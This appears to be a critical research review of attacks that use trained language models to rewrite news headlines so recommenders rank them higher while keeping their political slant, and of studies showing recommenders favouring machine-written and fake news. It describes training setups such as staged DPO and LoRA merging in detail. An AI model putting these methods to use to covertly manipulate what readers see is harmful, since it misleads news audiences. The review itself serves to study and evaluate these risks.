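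The combined data match the attacker's goal exactly, but few versions achieve both aims. Even the rank data were scarce. Zhao mentions fewer than 1,500 labelled examples in early experiments, where training all of the model's parameters led to overfitting. The combined data must be scarcer, because every preferred version in them also qualifies for the rank data.

Zhao therefore trains in stages, first using DPO to train one copy of Llama on the rank data and a separate copy on the slant data. For each weight matrix W that LoRA adapts, each copy learns an adjustment BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with a width of 8 hold 65,536 together.

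The second stage adds both adjustments to the original matrix:

W(merged) = W + B(rank) A(rank) + B(slant) A(slant).

Zhao then freezes this sum and trains a third, new adjustment on the combined data, again with DPO:

W(final) = W(merged) + B(new) A(new).

Simple addition can fail because the two specialists were not trained together. For example, if the rank specialist raises one of the layer's outputs by 0.3 for some input and the slant specialist lowers the same output by 0.3, that output is the same as if neither had been trained. Changes in one layer also alter the next layer's inputs, so a specialist's later adjustments act on inputs that did not occur in its training. The third adjustment is meant to correct these conflicts.

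The combined pairs may be poorly suited to this task, though, because the preferred version in every pair is better on both rank and slant. A model could order every pair correctly using only one of the two. The combined data leave out the hard cases, in which a version gains rank but loses the slant, or the reverse. A pair in which both versions reach the top 50 but only one keeps the slant would more directly teach a model to keep the slant while gaining rank.

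### How well BALANCE works

The experiments use only politics articles because articles on topics such as the weather rarely have a political slant. Zhao used 1,500 articles for training and 300 as targets, with the same mix of popularity as in the LANCE experiments. The detector classified 24.3% of the targets as left, 36.3% as center and 39.3% as right. Here Zhao calculates the boost success rate (BSR) over pairs of readers and articles, as Chen and colleagues do. The last column gives the best result among the seven other methods, which include LANCE, ATR-2FT and prompting with and without examples.

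| | BSR, LANCE | BSR, BALANCE | Title slant kept, BALANCE | Title and abstract slant kept, BALANCE | Title and abstract slant kept, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAML, MIND-small | 0.666 | 0.861 | 0.593 | 0.462 | 0.489 |
| NAML, MIND-large | 0.504 | 0.522 | 0.580 | 0.433 | 0.426 |
| NRMS, MIND-small | 0.568 | 0.595 | 0.673 | 0.547 | 0.457 |
| NRMS, MIND-large | 0.529 | 0.562 | 0.560 | 0.435 | 0.439 |
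| LSTUR, MIND-small | 0.529 | 0.566 | 0.566 | 0.483 | 0.432 |
| LSTUR, MIND-large | 0.512 | 0.545 | 0.557 | 0.513 | 0.436 |

BALANCE's BSR of 0.861 on NAML with MIND-small is the highest for any attack on these three recommenders, but in the other five settings its BSR is between 0.522 and 0.595, two to four points above LANCE's. If each rewrite moved an article the same way for every reader, chance alone could produce a BSR of up to about 0.56 with 300 articles. The results on NAML and LSTUR with MIND-large are below that.

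Exposure, here the share of readers with at least one target in their top K, shows the same contrast. On NAML, it rose from 0.436 to 0.967 with MIND-small but only from 0.069 to 0.089 with MIND-large.

Zhao doesn't explain the gap between the two datasets. Harder articles are probably not the reason, because the slant scores for rewrites without examples are identical to four decimal places on MIND-small and MIND-large, which suggests that the targets were the same. The recommenders did differ. NAML's AUC was 68.5 on MIND-small but only 64.7 on MIND-large, although the larger dataset has more than 14 times as many readers. LSTUR's AUC was only 56.9 on MIND-large. Both models did better on the full data in the MIND paper. A platform with that much data would presumably run a better model than these, and nobody knows how BALANCE would do against one.

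BALANCE also beat LANCE on rank in every setting while keeping the slant more often. This is hard to reconcile with Zhao's assumption that raising rank and keeping the slant conflict. Learning to keep the slant may teach the model to change less of the text, and smaller changes may be safer, as they may have been for LANCE's neutral rewrites. BALANCE also gets an extra round of training on versions that reached the top K, and that alone could account for two to four points.

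To find out which parts matter, Zhao tested five simpler versions:

- Training on rank data alone, which is LANCE's approach, gave good ranks but kept the slant poorly.
- Training on slant data alone did the opposite.
- Training on combined data alone sometimes beat untrained Llama, but it hardly improved the attack on NRMS with MIND-large and kept the slant less well on LSTUR. Zhao blames the shortage of data.
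- Mixing all three datasets at random worked badly, probably because the same version can be preferred in one dataset and rejected in another.
- Merging the two specialists without the final stage gave uneven results, notably on NRMS with MIND-large and LSTUR with MIND-small.

The full method got articles ranked highest and preserved their slant about as well as the slant specialist did. The final stage therefore seems to help, despite the limits of its training pairs.

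### How far to trust the slant detector

The claim that BALANCE preserves slant rests on PoliticalBiasBERT. From Zhao's description, this one detector appears to label the original articles, select the training pairs and grade the rewrites. Of the competing methods, only the prompts with examples made use of its labels, since the detector helped to choose the examples. BALANCE may have learned to keep an article's politics, or it may have learned which words affect this detector's labels. A second detector trained on other data, or a few human readers, could help to show which.

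The low scores suggest a different problem. GPT-4o and Llama had explicit instructions to keep the slant, yet by the detector's count they did so in only 33% to 49% of cases. If the detector assigned labels to the rewrites at random, in the same proportions as for the original articles, it would find a match in

0.243² + 0.363² + 0.393² ≈ 0.346,

or about 35% of cases. If it called every rewrite right-leaning, it would find a match in 39%. The worst prompted results are therefore no better than chance. BALANCE does better than that on title and abstract, but its 0.433 on NAML with MIND-large is only nine points above the random figure. Even the slant specialist, which had no other task than to keep the detector's label, did no more than roughly match BALANCE.

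One possible reason is that language models do change an article's political slant. Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025), in *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, had GPT-4o edit 11 articles and asked six people to rate the originals and the edited versions from −3 (left) to +3 (right). Articles that originally leaned left moved right by a median of 0.71 points, and those that leaned right moved left by 0.75. The sample is tiny, and only the first shift was statistically significant. Ratings far from neutral also tend to move towards it when people rate a second version, even if nothing important has changed. But *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports a similar effect for machine summaries.

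Zhao's results by slant fit this account. With only a prompt, Llama kept the center label most reliably, as expected of a model that drifts towards neutral wording. Training made it better at keeping the label of right-leaning articles, sometimes even when the training data concerned only rank. Zhao suggests this is because the training set contained more right-leaning than left-leaning articles. On MIND-large, BALANCE kept the right-leaning label best and had the most even results across the three groups.

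The other possible reason is that the detector's labels are unreliable on short texts. It learned from articles but had to classify headlines, alone or with an abstract. Gupta and colleagues rated the same articles by title, by the first three sentences, by the first ten and in full, and found that the ratings became stronger as the text grew longer. A label based on the weak signal in a title can flip when a rewrite replaces one harmless word with another. Baly and colleagues (2020) warn in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, which Zhao cites for the detector, that a classifier may learn to recognise the outlet instead of the politics, so they tested their own models on outlets that were missing from the training data. If a detector relies on an outlet's house style, any rewrite that removes the style could change the label without changing the politics.

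A simple control would show how much of the problem comes from the detector. Zhao could have asked people to make small, politically neutral changes to the 300 targets and counted how often the detector's label changed. If it changed in 40% of cases, BALANCE's title score of 0.593 would be about as good as the measure allows. If it almost never changed, BALANCE would be altering the slant of about four headlines in ten. In the study of AI browsers, a team member did a similar check, reviewing the labels for 25 articles and 75 summaries by hand to see whether a classifier trained on full articles would still work on summaries.

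Replacing the detector with a general language model would not obviously help. When Kaeberlein and Alikhani gave such a model the same articles and scales as their human raters, it did not reproduce the human ratings.

Three labels are also too few to capture some important changes. A mildly left-leaning story that becomes fiercely partisan still counts as left, so BALANCE would get full credit for it. Zhao mentions such shifts as a topic for future work. Gupta and colleagues' study has already shown a similar pattern, with machine-written articles more extreme than human-written ones on both sides.

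### Would anyone notice a change of slant?

Zhao offers two pieces of evidence that BALANCE is hard to notice. One is that the recommenders' accuracy changed by no more than 0.054% on any measure after the attack. As with LANCE, this evidence is weak, and it has no bearing on slant.

The other is a simulated user study like the one for LANCE. GPT-4o compared each original article with one rewrite each from the rank specialist, the slant specialist and BALANCE, and chose the rewrite closest to the original in content and slant. The slant specialist and BALANCE won more often than the rank specialist. Zhao infers that readers would be less likely to perceive such rewrites as altered.

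But GPT-4o saw the original, which a reader of a news site normally doesn't. The test therefore measures how closely a rewrite resembles its source, not whether it looks suspicious on its own. The slant specialist may also have won because it changed less of the text. A more informative test would have shown people single headlines, some original and some rewritten, and asked them to mark the ones that seemed out of place.

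Evidence suggests that human readers might miss a change of slant. Gupta and colleagues gave 24 people some training in media bias and showed them three or four sentences at a time from articles written to be slanted. The participants chose left or right in 92% of cases, but their answers matched the classifier's in only 63%. Readers of a single headline would have less text to judge from. A loss of slant might even make an article more convincing. Kaeberlein and Alikhani's raters rated GPT-4o's edited versions slightly more factual on average than the originals, though the difference was not statistically reliable.

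Zhao's argument about platforms assumes that a platform has a political stance and watches for articles that conflict with it. This could be true of a partisan site, but it fits an aggregator such as Microsoft News much less well, because it carries outlets with many different politics. Under some proposed ranking systems, keeping the slant would even work against the attacker. *Bias-Mitigating News Search with BiasRank*, for example, proposes demoting biased articles, so a partisan story would rank higher there if the rewrite made it neutral.

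Confirmation bias is a more plausible reason to keep the slant. A conservative reader may be less likely to click on a conservative outlet's story if its headline now sounds liberal, so a rewrite that raises the story's rank could still lose the click. BALANCE's experiments can't test this because no reader saw the rewritten headlines. The results by "ideological group" in Zhao's thesis compare left, center and right articles, not readers. A first step would be to estimate each MIND reader's leaning from the articles they clicked, then check whether rewrites that keep the slant rise further in the rankings for readers on the same side.

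## Do recommenders favour machine-written news when nobody is gaming them?

A publisher may use a language model to tidy up a story without trying to raise its rank. If recommenders score machine-written text higher anyway, that publisher gains readers, and part of the apparent success of attacks comes from machine wording in general. Two simulation studies found such a preference, one for shop products and one for celebrity news. The experiments on MIND point the other way. When Zhao and colleagues had language models rewrite stories without any feedback on rank, more than half of the stories did not rise in rank. Both results may be right, because the experiments use different encoders and count different readers.

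### Source bias in search and shopping

The idea that recommenders might favour machine-written news comes from research on search engines. A neural retriever turns a query and a document into vectors and compares them, much as a news recommender compares a reader with an article. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) credits Dai and colleagues with first showing, in 2024, that retrievers built on pretrained language models tend to rank machine-written documents above human-written ones of similar meaning. This tendency is called source bias.

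Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Source Echo Chamber*, looked for the same bias in recommendation, where it could feed on itself because a recommender learns from clicks on its own suggestions. They used Amazon data on health, beauty and sports products. ChatGPT, Llama 2, Mistral and Gemini Pro rewrote the product descriptions on a bare request to rewrite the text, and every original then competed with its machine copy in the same list. The four recommenders, which predict the next product a customer will review, used vectors from a frozen BERT or from RoBERTa, a later variant. Zhou and colleagues measured the preference as

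Δ = (human − machine) / (average of the two) × 100%.

Here "human" is the ranking score when only the original of the product that the customer went on to review counts as correct, and "machine" is the score when only its copy counts. A negative Δ means the copies rank higher. With SASRec, one of the four recommenders, and BERT vectors, nDCG@5 on health products was 32.7 for the originals and 47.6 for the copies, so Δ was −37%. The copies did better in 85 of the 88 combinations of recommender, encoder, product category and language model that Zhou and colleagues report, and all three exceptions involved ChatGPT's rewrites.

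Small differences in score can produce gaps of this size. A copy and its original describe the same product, so they usually rank close together, and a tiny but consistent advantage puts the copy first nearly every time. In a small check, three colleagues for each product category chose between the two versions in 50 cases from that category. Zhou and colleagues take their votes to mean that the rewriting would not change what people buy.

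The next experiment put machine-written copies into users' histories in steps of 10%, without changing the recommenders. The more machine text a history contained, the more strongly every recommender favoured machine text among the candidates. This is expected of a system that matches candidates to past clicks, because any quirk that machine-written texts share then appears on both sides of the dot product.

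The last experiment closed the loop. A recommender trained on human text ranks the mixed list, a simulated customer picks something, and the recommender retrains on the result, with histories that contain as much machine text as the customers chose in the previous round. The chance that a customer looks at the item in place k is

P(k) = k^(−η),

where η controls how quickly attention falls off down the list. Zhou and colleagues set η to infinity, which means that customers only ever look at the first item. The preference for machine text grew with each round and then levelled off. On health products, Δ for nDCG@5 was between −109% and −122% without any countermeasure, so the copies scored roughly three and a half to four times as high as the originals. The recommenders also became less accurate, losing between 3 and 16 points of nDCG@3 over twenty rounds.

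When users choose whatever is ranked first, a recommender that retrains on their choices is largely learning from its own output, so any early lead should grow. But when Zhou and colleagues repeated the loop with three click models that learn from data, the bias grew even more. An early lead that grows also can't explain the result on beauty products, where the recommenders at first leaned towards human text but ended up favouring the machine copies.

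How much of this applies to news is uncertain, mainly because headlines are short. Zhou and colleagues excluded descriptions of fewer than 20 words from the training data because language models often expand short texts when they rewrite them. The average headline in MIND is shorter than that.

### Truth decay

The one study of this question on news is *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, by Hu, Sheng and colleagues. They were less interested in human against machine text than in real against fake news, and in whether machine writing changes which of the two ranks higher. They sort news by how much of the work a language model does:

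- L0 is news written entirely by people.
- At L1, the model paraphrases a human article.
- At L2, it rewrites the article to make it more convincing, keeping the core content.
- At L3, it composes a new article from the title and some of the original's sentences.

Two higher levels, at which the model also chooses the subject or works without any supervision, exist only on paper so far.

MIND doesn't record which stories are true, so Hu and colleagues started from GossipCop. This collection contains 14,248 real and 4,592 fake stories, as judged by a fact-checking website, and records of how they spread on Twitter. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B each paraphrased all the real stories and wrote versions of the fake ones at all three levels, producing about 56,000 items in total. Three people compared 400 of these with their originals. All the paraphrases and L2 versions in the sample described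 the same events as the originals, as did at least 90% of the L3 versions.

To get readers, Hu and colleagues treated every tweet, retweet or comment about a story as a click. This gave them 5,000 users and 46,910 interactions. Each candidate list holds 20 stories, ten real and ten fake, of which the user had shared or commented on one. The recommenders were LSTUR and NRMS on top of a frozen BERT, and the main measure is the lead of real news,

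lead = (real − fake) / fake × 100%,

where "real" and "fake" are the shares of the top five places that each kind of story occupies.

With only human-written text, real stories took 56.6% of those places on LSTUR and 56.0% on NRMS, leads of 30.6% and 27.4% over fake stories. Hu and colleagues describe this as a natural defence against fake news, but it could also result from how the lists were built. The collection has three real stories for every fake one, so users probably shared more real stories, yet every list contains ten of each. A real story in a list is therefore more likely than a fake one to be the story the user shared, and the recommender can learn what real stories look like without learning anything about truth.

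Hu and colleagues first added machine-written news only to the candidate lists, leaving the recommenders and reading histories unchanged. They paired each human story with a machine-written version, which doubled each list to 40 stories. The table shows the lead of real news in per cent.

| | No machine text | Fakes at L1 | Fakes at L2 | Fakes at L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTUR, Llama 3.1 | 30.6 | 13.5 | −0.8 | 13.7 |
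| NRMS, Llama 3.1 | 27.4 | 9.4 | −0.6 | 8.9 |
| LSTUR, GPT-4o mini | 30.6 | 16.9 | 10.7 | 23.0 |
| NRMS, GPT-4o mini | 27.4 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 26.3 |

The lead shrank in every case, and with Llama's L2 fakes it disappeared. This is what Hu and colleagues call truth decay.

But part of the drop comes from the cutoff. The first column covers the top five of 20 stories, while the others cover the top five of 40, where every story appears twice. Five places in the longer list therefore hold only two or three different stories, and the lead of real news is smaller near the top even without machine text. On LSTUR, it is 37.5% over the top ten and 30.6% over the top five. Adding machine-written versions can't change the order of the human-written stories among themselves, since each score depends only on the reader and the story. Yet on LSTUR with Llama's paraphrases, human-written real stories took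 25.6% of the top places and human-written fakes 23.1%, a lead of just 11%. Most of that fall must come from the cutoff. Comparing the top five of the short list with the top ten of the long one would have been fairer.

There may be no decay left at L1 after allowing for this. Among the machine-written stories alone, real news led by 12% to 27% at that level, a larger lead than among the human-written stories in all four combinations. Paraphrasing by itself seems to have helped real news slightly.

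The difference between L1 and L2 is more reliable, because both use lists of 40. Fakes that a model had rewritten to be more convincing took 26% to 27% of the top places, against about 24% for fakes it had merely paraphrased. Hu and colleagues only paraphrased the real stories, reasoning that a freer rewrite could make a true story false. That precaution is sensible, but it means the experiment compares fakes rewritten to be convincing with real stories that were only lightly edited. Real stories might regain the lead if a model also rewrote them to be more convincing.

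The recommenders showed a small source bias towards machine-written news in all twelve experiments. Machine-written stories of both kinds took between 50.4% and 55.3% of the top five places, where a recommender with no preference would have given them 50%.

### When machine text reaches the histories and the training data

Next, Hu and colleagues replaced a growing share of each user's reading history with machine-written versions of the same stories. Real news generally had a smaller lead than in the original lists, but the trend depended on which model wrote the text. The lead shrank further as the share of Llama's L2 and L3 fakes grew. With GPT-4o mini, it hardly changed at L2 and rose slightly at L3, exceeding the original lead at some shares. Paraphrased fakes made no difference with either model.

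Finally, they replaced the training data as well. The lead of real news was again smaller than without machine text. It stayed steady with L1 fakes and shrank markedly with L2 fakes, sometimes reversing. With L3 fakes, fake news led once the share of machine text was high enough. This is the most worrying result in the study, because platforms routinely retrain on recent data.

Hu and colleagues swap the text but keep the old interactions, without simulating how readers would respond to the new version. They therefore assume that someone who shared a human-written rumour would have been equally likely to share the machine-written one. Tweets are also an imperfect record of reading, because people share stories they haven't opened and comment on stories they dislike, while those who read without tweeting leave no record. Finally, the stories are about celebrities, and the fake ones are typically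 invented rumours, so results may differ for political or health news.

### Is familiarity the reason?

Hu and colleagues suggest that recommenders favour text that their language model can predict easily. BERT might form a better vector for such low-perplexity text, which might then score higher.

Some of the measurements are consistent with recommenders favouring text with lower perplexity. Among human-written stories, the real ones have lower perplexity than the fakes and rank higher. Among machine-written stories, the fakes have lower perplexity, and it falls further from L1 to L3, which matches the results after retraining.

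The results before retraining don't fit the perplexity explanation. L3 fakes have the lowest perplexity of all, so they should have ranked best when they first entered the candidate lists. They took only 20% to 24% of the top places, less than the human-written fakes in all four combinations, while the L2 versions did well. BERT stayed frozen throughout, so each story's perplexity was the same in both experiments. Training the layers above BERT turned the L3 fakes from the weakest into the strongest. The evidence also only compares a few large groups of stories that differ in style and content as well as perplexity, so it can't show that perplexity affects a story's rank.

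*Perplexity Trap* comes closer to a real experiment, though it studies search. It had a language model rewrite documents at different sampling temperatures, a setting that controls how random the word choice is, and compared the perplexity of the rewrites with the relevance scores a retriever gave them. This varies perplexity more directly while keeping the subject the same. The paper concludes that retrievers overrate documents with low perplexity.

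Later work on search disputes this. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) tracked the preference through the stages of training and found that it depends on the data. Fine-tuning on MS MARCO, a popular collection of search queries and passages, consistently made retrievers favour machine text. Fine-tuning on NQ320K made them favour human text, and SciFact had no consistent effect. Perplexity did not predict the preferences, even when the researchers calculated it using the retriever itself. Why only some human-written collections produce the bias is still unknown.

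*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) offers a mechanism from search. In the training data, texts labelled as right answers tend to share certain surface features. A retriever learns to use these features as a shortcut, and machine-written text has more of them. Nobody has tested this on news, but it could easily apply there too, because a news recommender also learns from labels, which are clicks. It would come to favour whichever kind of text, machine or human, more closely resembled the stories people had clicked.

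Attack experiments on MIND suggest that low perplexity alone isn't enough to raise an article's rank. On NAML, the rewrites that Zhao and colleagues got from Llama with a prompt alone had about the same perplexity as LANCE's, far below that of the original articles. Yet only 45% of the Llama rewrites improved an article's average rank, compared with 69% of LANCE's. GPT-3.5's rewrites had almost the same perplexity as the originals and did about as badly as Llama's. The perplexity figures come from GPT-2 rather than the recommender's own BERT, so this evidence isn't decisive.

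### Why did plain rewriting fail on MIND?

The table shows the results when language models rewrote the target articles without learning from the articles' ranks. Each cell gives the boost success rate (BSR), then the average number of places gained. The first three rows come from Zhao and colleagues and the last from Chen and colleagues.

| | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.43 / −1,192 | 0.41 / −1,931 | 0.43 / −1,430 |
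| GPT-3.5 | 0.42 / −1,303 | 0.41 / −1,722 | 0.43 / −1,172 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 / −827 | 0.44 / −1,183 | 0.45 / −863 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.503 / −98 | 0.511 / 196 | 0.506 / −384 |

When given popular stories as a guide, the first three models reached a BSR of 0.42 to 0.47. Every BSR in the table for the two GPT models is too low to be explained by chance, so their rewrites seem to have done harm. Gemma's rewrites, for which Chen and colleagues count BSR differently, made almost no difference on average. Neither set of results shows a general preference for machine-written text.

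The encoders are the most promising explanation. Zhou and colleagues and Hu and colleagues take vectors from a frozen BERT-type model, so the recommender inherits any leaning that model has. Zhao and colleagues fine-tune BERT on clicks on ordinary news from 2019, which could remove or reverse the leaning, as training on NQ320K did for search. Chen and colleagues use only BERT's word vectors, so their news encoder doesn't contain a working language model. No text could be familiar to it in Hu and colleagues' sense, and a BSR close to one half is what their theory would predict. This pattern suggests that the encoder matters, but the studies differ in so much else that it could be a coincidence.

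A second difference is which readers' rankings each study counts. List length alone can't explain the results, because a rewrite that raises a story's score for a reader can't lower its rank for that reader, whether it has 39 rivals or 42,000. But Zhou and colleagues look only at products that the customer went on to review, and Hu and colleagues look only at the top five places. An average over the full catalogue consists mostly of rankings for readers who would never have clicked the story. If a machine rewrite makes a story's subject plainer, the story's score could rise for the few readers who care about the subject and fall for everyone else. The story would then do better at the top of lists and worse on average.

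On NAML, plain rewriting moved more target articles into readers' top 50, although the articles' average rank got worse with each model. The average reader's top 50 contained 0.29 of the target articles before rewriting, and 0.43 after rewriting with GPT-4o, 0.48 with GPT-3.5 and 0.50 with Llama. Zhao and colleagues report such gains for prompted models in general, but their figures show them clearly only for NAML. On NRMS, all of the prompted rewrites reduced the number of targets in the top 50, and on LSTUR the results were mixed.

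In Zhao and colleagues' simpler explanation of the gains, rewriting without direction makes ranks more variable. Some stories rise and others fall a long way, but only the rises show up in a top 50. Their figures can't distinguish this from a real preference among interested readers. The same doubt applies to truth decay, because machine text could take more than half of the top five places if its scores were more variable but no higher on average. If so, it should also crowd the bottom of the lists, but Hu and colleagues don't report whether it does.

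The models could rewrite abstracts only for NAML, which supports the idea that length matters. The models rewrote passages of articles in Hu and colleagues' study and product descriptions in Zhou and colleagues', while Gemma had only headlines. Length can't be the full explanation, however, because the average rank on NAML fell too.

The wording of the prompts explains less of the difference than one might expect. Zhou and colleagues asked only for a rewrite, while the prompts on MIND asked for text that would attract readers or rank well, which might push a model towards phrases that recommenders score low. But Hu and colleagues' L2 prompt also asked for more than a rewrite, and it produced the fakes that rose most in the candidate lists. The subject matter may be more important. Gossip has its own vocabulary, and a rewrite that suits it could easily work badly on a budget report. No study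 has applied the same rewrites to both kinds of news.

The age of the language models adds to the uncertainty. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024, and three of Zhou and colleagues' four models are about as old or older. Gemma 4 did much less damage to headlines than Zhao and colleagues' models did. This could be because newer models write text closer to what recommenders have learned to favour, or only because Chen and colleagues built their recommenders differently. Zhou and colleagues also found that the size of the preference varied a good deal even among models of one generation. With SASRec and BERT on beauty products, Δ was −29% for ChatGPT's copies and −62% for Gemini Pro's.

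## How much would these attacks change what readers see?

LANCE moved its targets on NAML up by an average of 2,876 places, and TDP-CP, the poisoning attack, doubled its targets' mean reciprocal rank (MRR) on NRMS. It is hard to tell from either number how many more people would see a story. Few readers scroll past the first few dozen headlines, so moving a story from place 21,000 to place 18,000 doesn't change what readers see. Measures of how often targets get near the top of the list are more useful, but the papers define them differently. The experiments also leave out much of what a live news service does before and after it ranks articles by their text.

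### Same names, different measures

Zhao and colleagues base the boost success rate (BSR) on each target's average rank, so their 300 targets give 300 outcomes. The results for BALANCE and those of Chen and colleagues are based on reader–article pairs instead. Chen and colleagues use 50,000 reading histories, which gives 15 million outcomes, and they treat an unchanged rank as a failure.

The two ways of counting can give different results. Suppose a rewrite raises a story by 1,000 places for 40% of readers and lowers it by 100 places for the other 60%. Its average rank improves by 340 places, which counts as a full success under Zhao and colleagues' measure, but the share of successful pairs is only 0.4. The results are also less certain than 15 million pairs would suggest, because outcomes for the same article tend to be correlated, which makes the effective sample much closer to 300. Chen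 and colleagues average over five training runs, but each run uses the same targets.

Exposure@50 also has two meanings. Zhao and colleagues describe it as the share of readers who see target articles in their top 50. But in nearly every row of their results, it is about 50 times Appear@50, the share of all top-50 places that targets occupy. Multiplying that share by 50 gives the average number of targets in a reader's top 50, so their exposure figures must be average counts, as Chen and colleagues define the measure. BALANCE's exposure is a share of readers.

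| | What BSR counts | What exposure measures |
|---|---|---|
| LANCE, Zhao and colleagues | articles whose average rank improves | targets in the average reader's top 50 |
| BALANCE | reader–article pairs in which the rank improves | share of readers with at least one target in their top K |
| PACT, Chen and colleagues | reader–article pairs in which the rank improves | targets in the average reader's top 50 |

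BSR can therefore be compared between BALANCE and PACT, and exposure between LANCE and PACT. An average of 0.79 targets per reader could mean that 79% of readers have one target each, or that 16% have five each, so converting the average into a share of readers requires the individual lists. But the average can't be smaller than the share. BALANCE gave 96.7% of readers at least one target on NAML with MIND-small, so readers had at least 0.967 targets on average, more than the 0.79 that LANCE achieved. But BALANCE's targets were all politics stories, and 43.6% of readers already had at least one of them before the attack.

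TDP-CP's results don't fit either scale. The only metric reported is MRR, apparently measured on lists so short that every article was in the top 50 before any attack. LANCE's effect on the average target would also barely show up in MRR, because a climb from rank 21,001 to 18,125 adds less than 0.00001 to an article's reciprocal rank. TDP-CP's gain on NRMS is roughly equivalent to moving from sixth place to third. A reader could well notice that, but the experiment only covers targets that the service has already chosen for a short list.

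### What would chance alone do?

If someone scattered 300 targets at random among the 42,416 articles that Chen and colleagues rank, the average reader's top 50 would contain

300 × 50 / 42,416 ≈ 0.35

of them. Zhao and colleagues' list is about the same length, so the same baseline applies to their results. The table shows the number of targets in the average reader's top 50.

| | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
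|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Original articles | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| After LANCE | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

On NAML, LANCE nearly tripled the count, to a little over twice what random placement would give. On NRMS, it nearly quadrupled the count, but only because the count started so low, and the result was just above chance. On LSTUR, the count doubled but was still less than a quarter of the chance level. The paper's 141% improvement over the best rival method on NRMS is the difference between 0.17 and 0.41 of an article in a list of 50.

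For a single publisher with one story, the effect is smaller still. Dividing the NAML counts by 300 gives the average share of readers who have a given target in their top 50. That share rose from about 0.10% to 0.26%, or from roughly 970 to 2,630 readers on a service with a million. Some publishers would welcome the extra readers, but the average target was still 43% of the way down the catalogue, and all 300 targets together filled only 1.6% of the top-50 places.

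A few large successes may also account for much of the average gain. An article that enters every reader's top 50 adds 1 to the count, so a single story that reached half the readers could account for the whole gain on NAML. Likewise, one very successful story could explain most of BALANCE's 96.7%. The average article in the catalogue must appear in 50 of every 42,416 top-50 lists, so a typical sample of 300 should start near 0.35, but LSTUR's targets started at 0.04. Such low starting counts suggest that a small set of articles fills most of the top places. If so, exposure depends heavily on which 300 articles a team happens to draw. Neither paper reports how the gains were spread over the targets.

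Trial and error on each article may work much better, as TextFooler's sixfold gain in exposure on news suggests, but a publisher would rarely have the feedback this requires.

### A better average rank with fewer readers

Chen and colleagues' results for recommenders without a defence amount to a partial replication of the earlier work, with newer language models and attacks that rewrite only headlines. Each cell in the table gives the BSR, then the number of targets in the average reader's top 50.

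| | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, prompt only | 0.503 / 0.124 | 0.511 / 0.395 | 0.506 / 0.202 |
| ATR-2FT | 0.557 / 0.120 | 0.562 / 0.337 | 0.518 / 0.164 |
| LANCE | 0.571 / 0.134 | 0.614 / 0.315 | 0.566 / 0.150 |

LANCE works on all three recommenders as measured by BSR, and its average ranks improved too. But its advantage over plain prompting in exposure mostly failed to replicate. In the original study, the average reader's top 50 on NRMS contained 0.41 targets after LANCE and at most 0.10 after any prompted rewrite. Chen and colleagues found the reverse, with 0.315 after LANCE and 0.395 after plain prompting. The trained attacks did worse than prompting in five of six comparisons, and LANCE led by 0.01 targets in the sixth, on NAML.

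A rewrite can improve a story's average rank while reducing the number of readers who see it. Suppose a story ranks 30th for one reader and 40,000th for another, and a new headline moves it to 80th and 30,000th. Its average rank improves by almost 5,000 places, but it is no longer in either reader's top 50.

This is unsurprising for ATR-2FT, whose training loss mostly raises average scores. It is more surprising for LANCE, which learns from rewrites that entered some reader's top 50. Part of the reason may be that a rewrite counts as a success only if the original was outside that reader's top 50. Training therefore doesn't reward LANCE for keeping a story in a top 50 it had already reached.

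Chen and colleagues do not report the exposure of the original articles, so the net effect of any of these attacks is unknown. Prompting barely changed the average rank. If prompting also left exposure about the same, LANCE reduced exposure by a fifth on NRMS and by a quarter on LSTUR. But that assumption is doubtful, because in Zhao and colleagues' study prompted rewrites made the average rank worse on NAML while clearly raising exposure. Calculating the missing counts from the same recommenders would take little computation.

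The test also limited the attacker somewhat. Each target got only one rewrite, and if the language model's output was invalid, the original headline stayed in place and still counted as part of the attack. A real publisher could generate twenty headlines, test them on a surrogate recommender and publish the best.

### What a live service adds

For every reader, both teams rank the whole catalogue, including articles that a live service would have dropped as stale. Services normally select a smaller set of fresh candidates before ranking them in detail. If a service drew 200 candidates at random from the catalogue, LANCE's average target on NAML would rise from about 99th to about 85th.

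The size of this candidate set determines which measure matters. A reader who looks at the first 20 of 200 candidates sees the top tenth of the list. Predicting whether a target would be among them requires knowing how often it reaches the top tenth of the full catalogue, which is about the first 4,200 places. Counting only the top 50 of the full catalogue is therefore far too narrow, and some of the movement it misses could affect what readers see. Average rank is too broad, because it also counts movement in the bottom half. Neither paper reports how often targets reach the top tenth.

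Google Discover, a personalised feed on Android phones and in Google's apps, screens stories before they can appear, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover*. Google presented this "eligibility gate" at an event in Zurich on 4 December 2026. It removes content that breaks Discover's policies or fails a quality check. Wording that would rank well doesn't help a publisher whose stories are removed at this stage, although the quality check may itself depend partly on the text.

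The publisher's record matters too. In February, Google (2026) announced an update meant to show less clickbait and more stories from local sites and sites with expertise in a subject. Google judges expertise topic by topic, so a local paper with a gardening section could qualify on gardening, while a film site with one gardening article probably couldn't. NAML, NRMS and LSTUR don't receive information about the publisher, so in the experiments an unknown site has no disadvantage against a national newspaper. A penalty for clickbait would also work against rewrites that overstate a story, such as LANCE's headline about coffee saving your heart.

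Readers may not see the attacker's headline. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) reports that Google Discover puts its own machine-written headlines, many of them misleading, on "trending topic" stories. Press Gazette's *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* reports that Google has also begun replacing some links with a machine-written summary of several publishers' stories. If Discover still uses the publisher's text to rank these stories, an attacker could write a headline for the recommender without worrying that it might put readers off.

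The offline experiments leave out how readers react to the new headline once the story is in their feed. A live service can quickly demote a story that nobody opens, so a rewrite that ranks well at first could lose its place within hours. If the rewrite also attracts clicks, the story could rise further, and the new wording would then enter the data for the next round of training. The experiments can't show which outcome would be more common.

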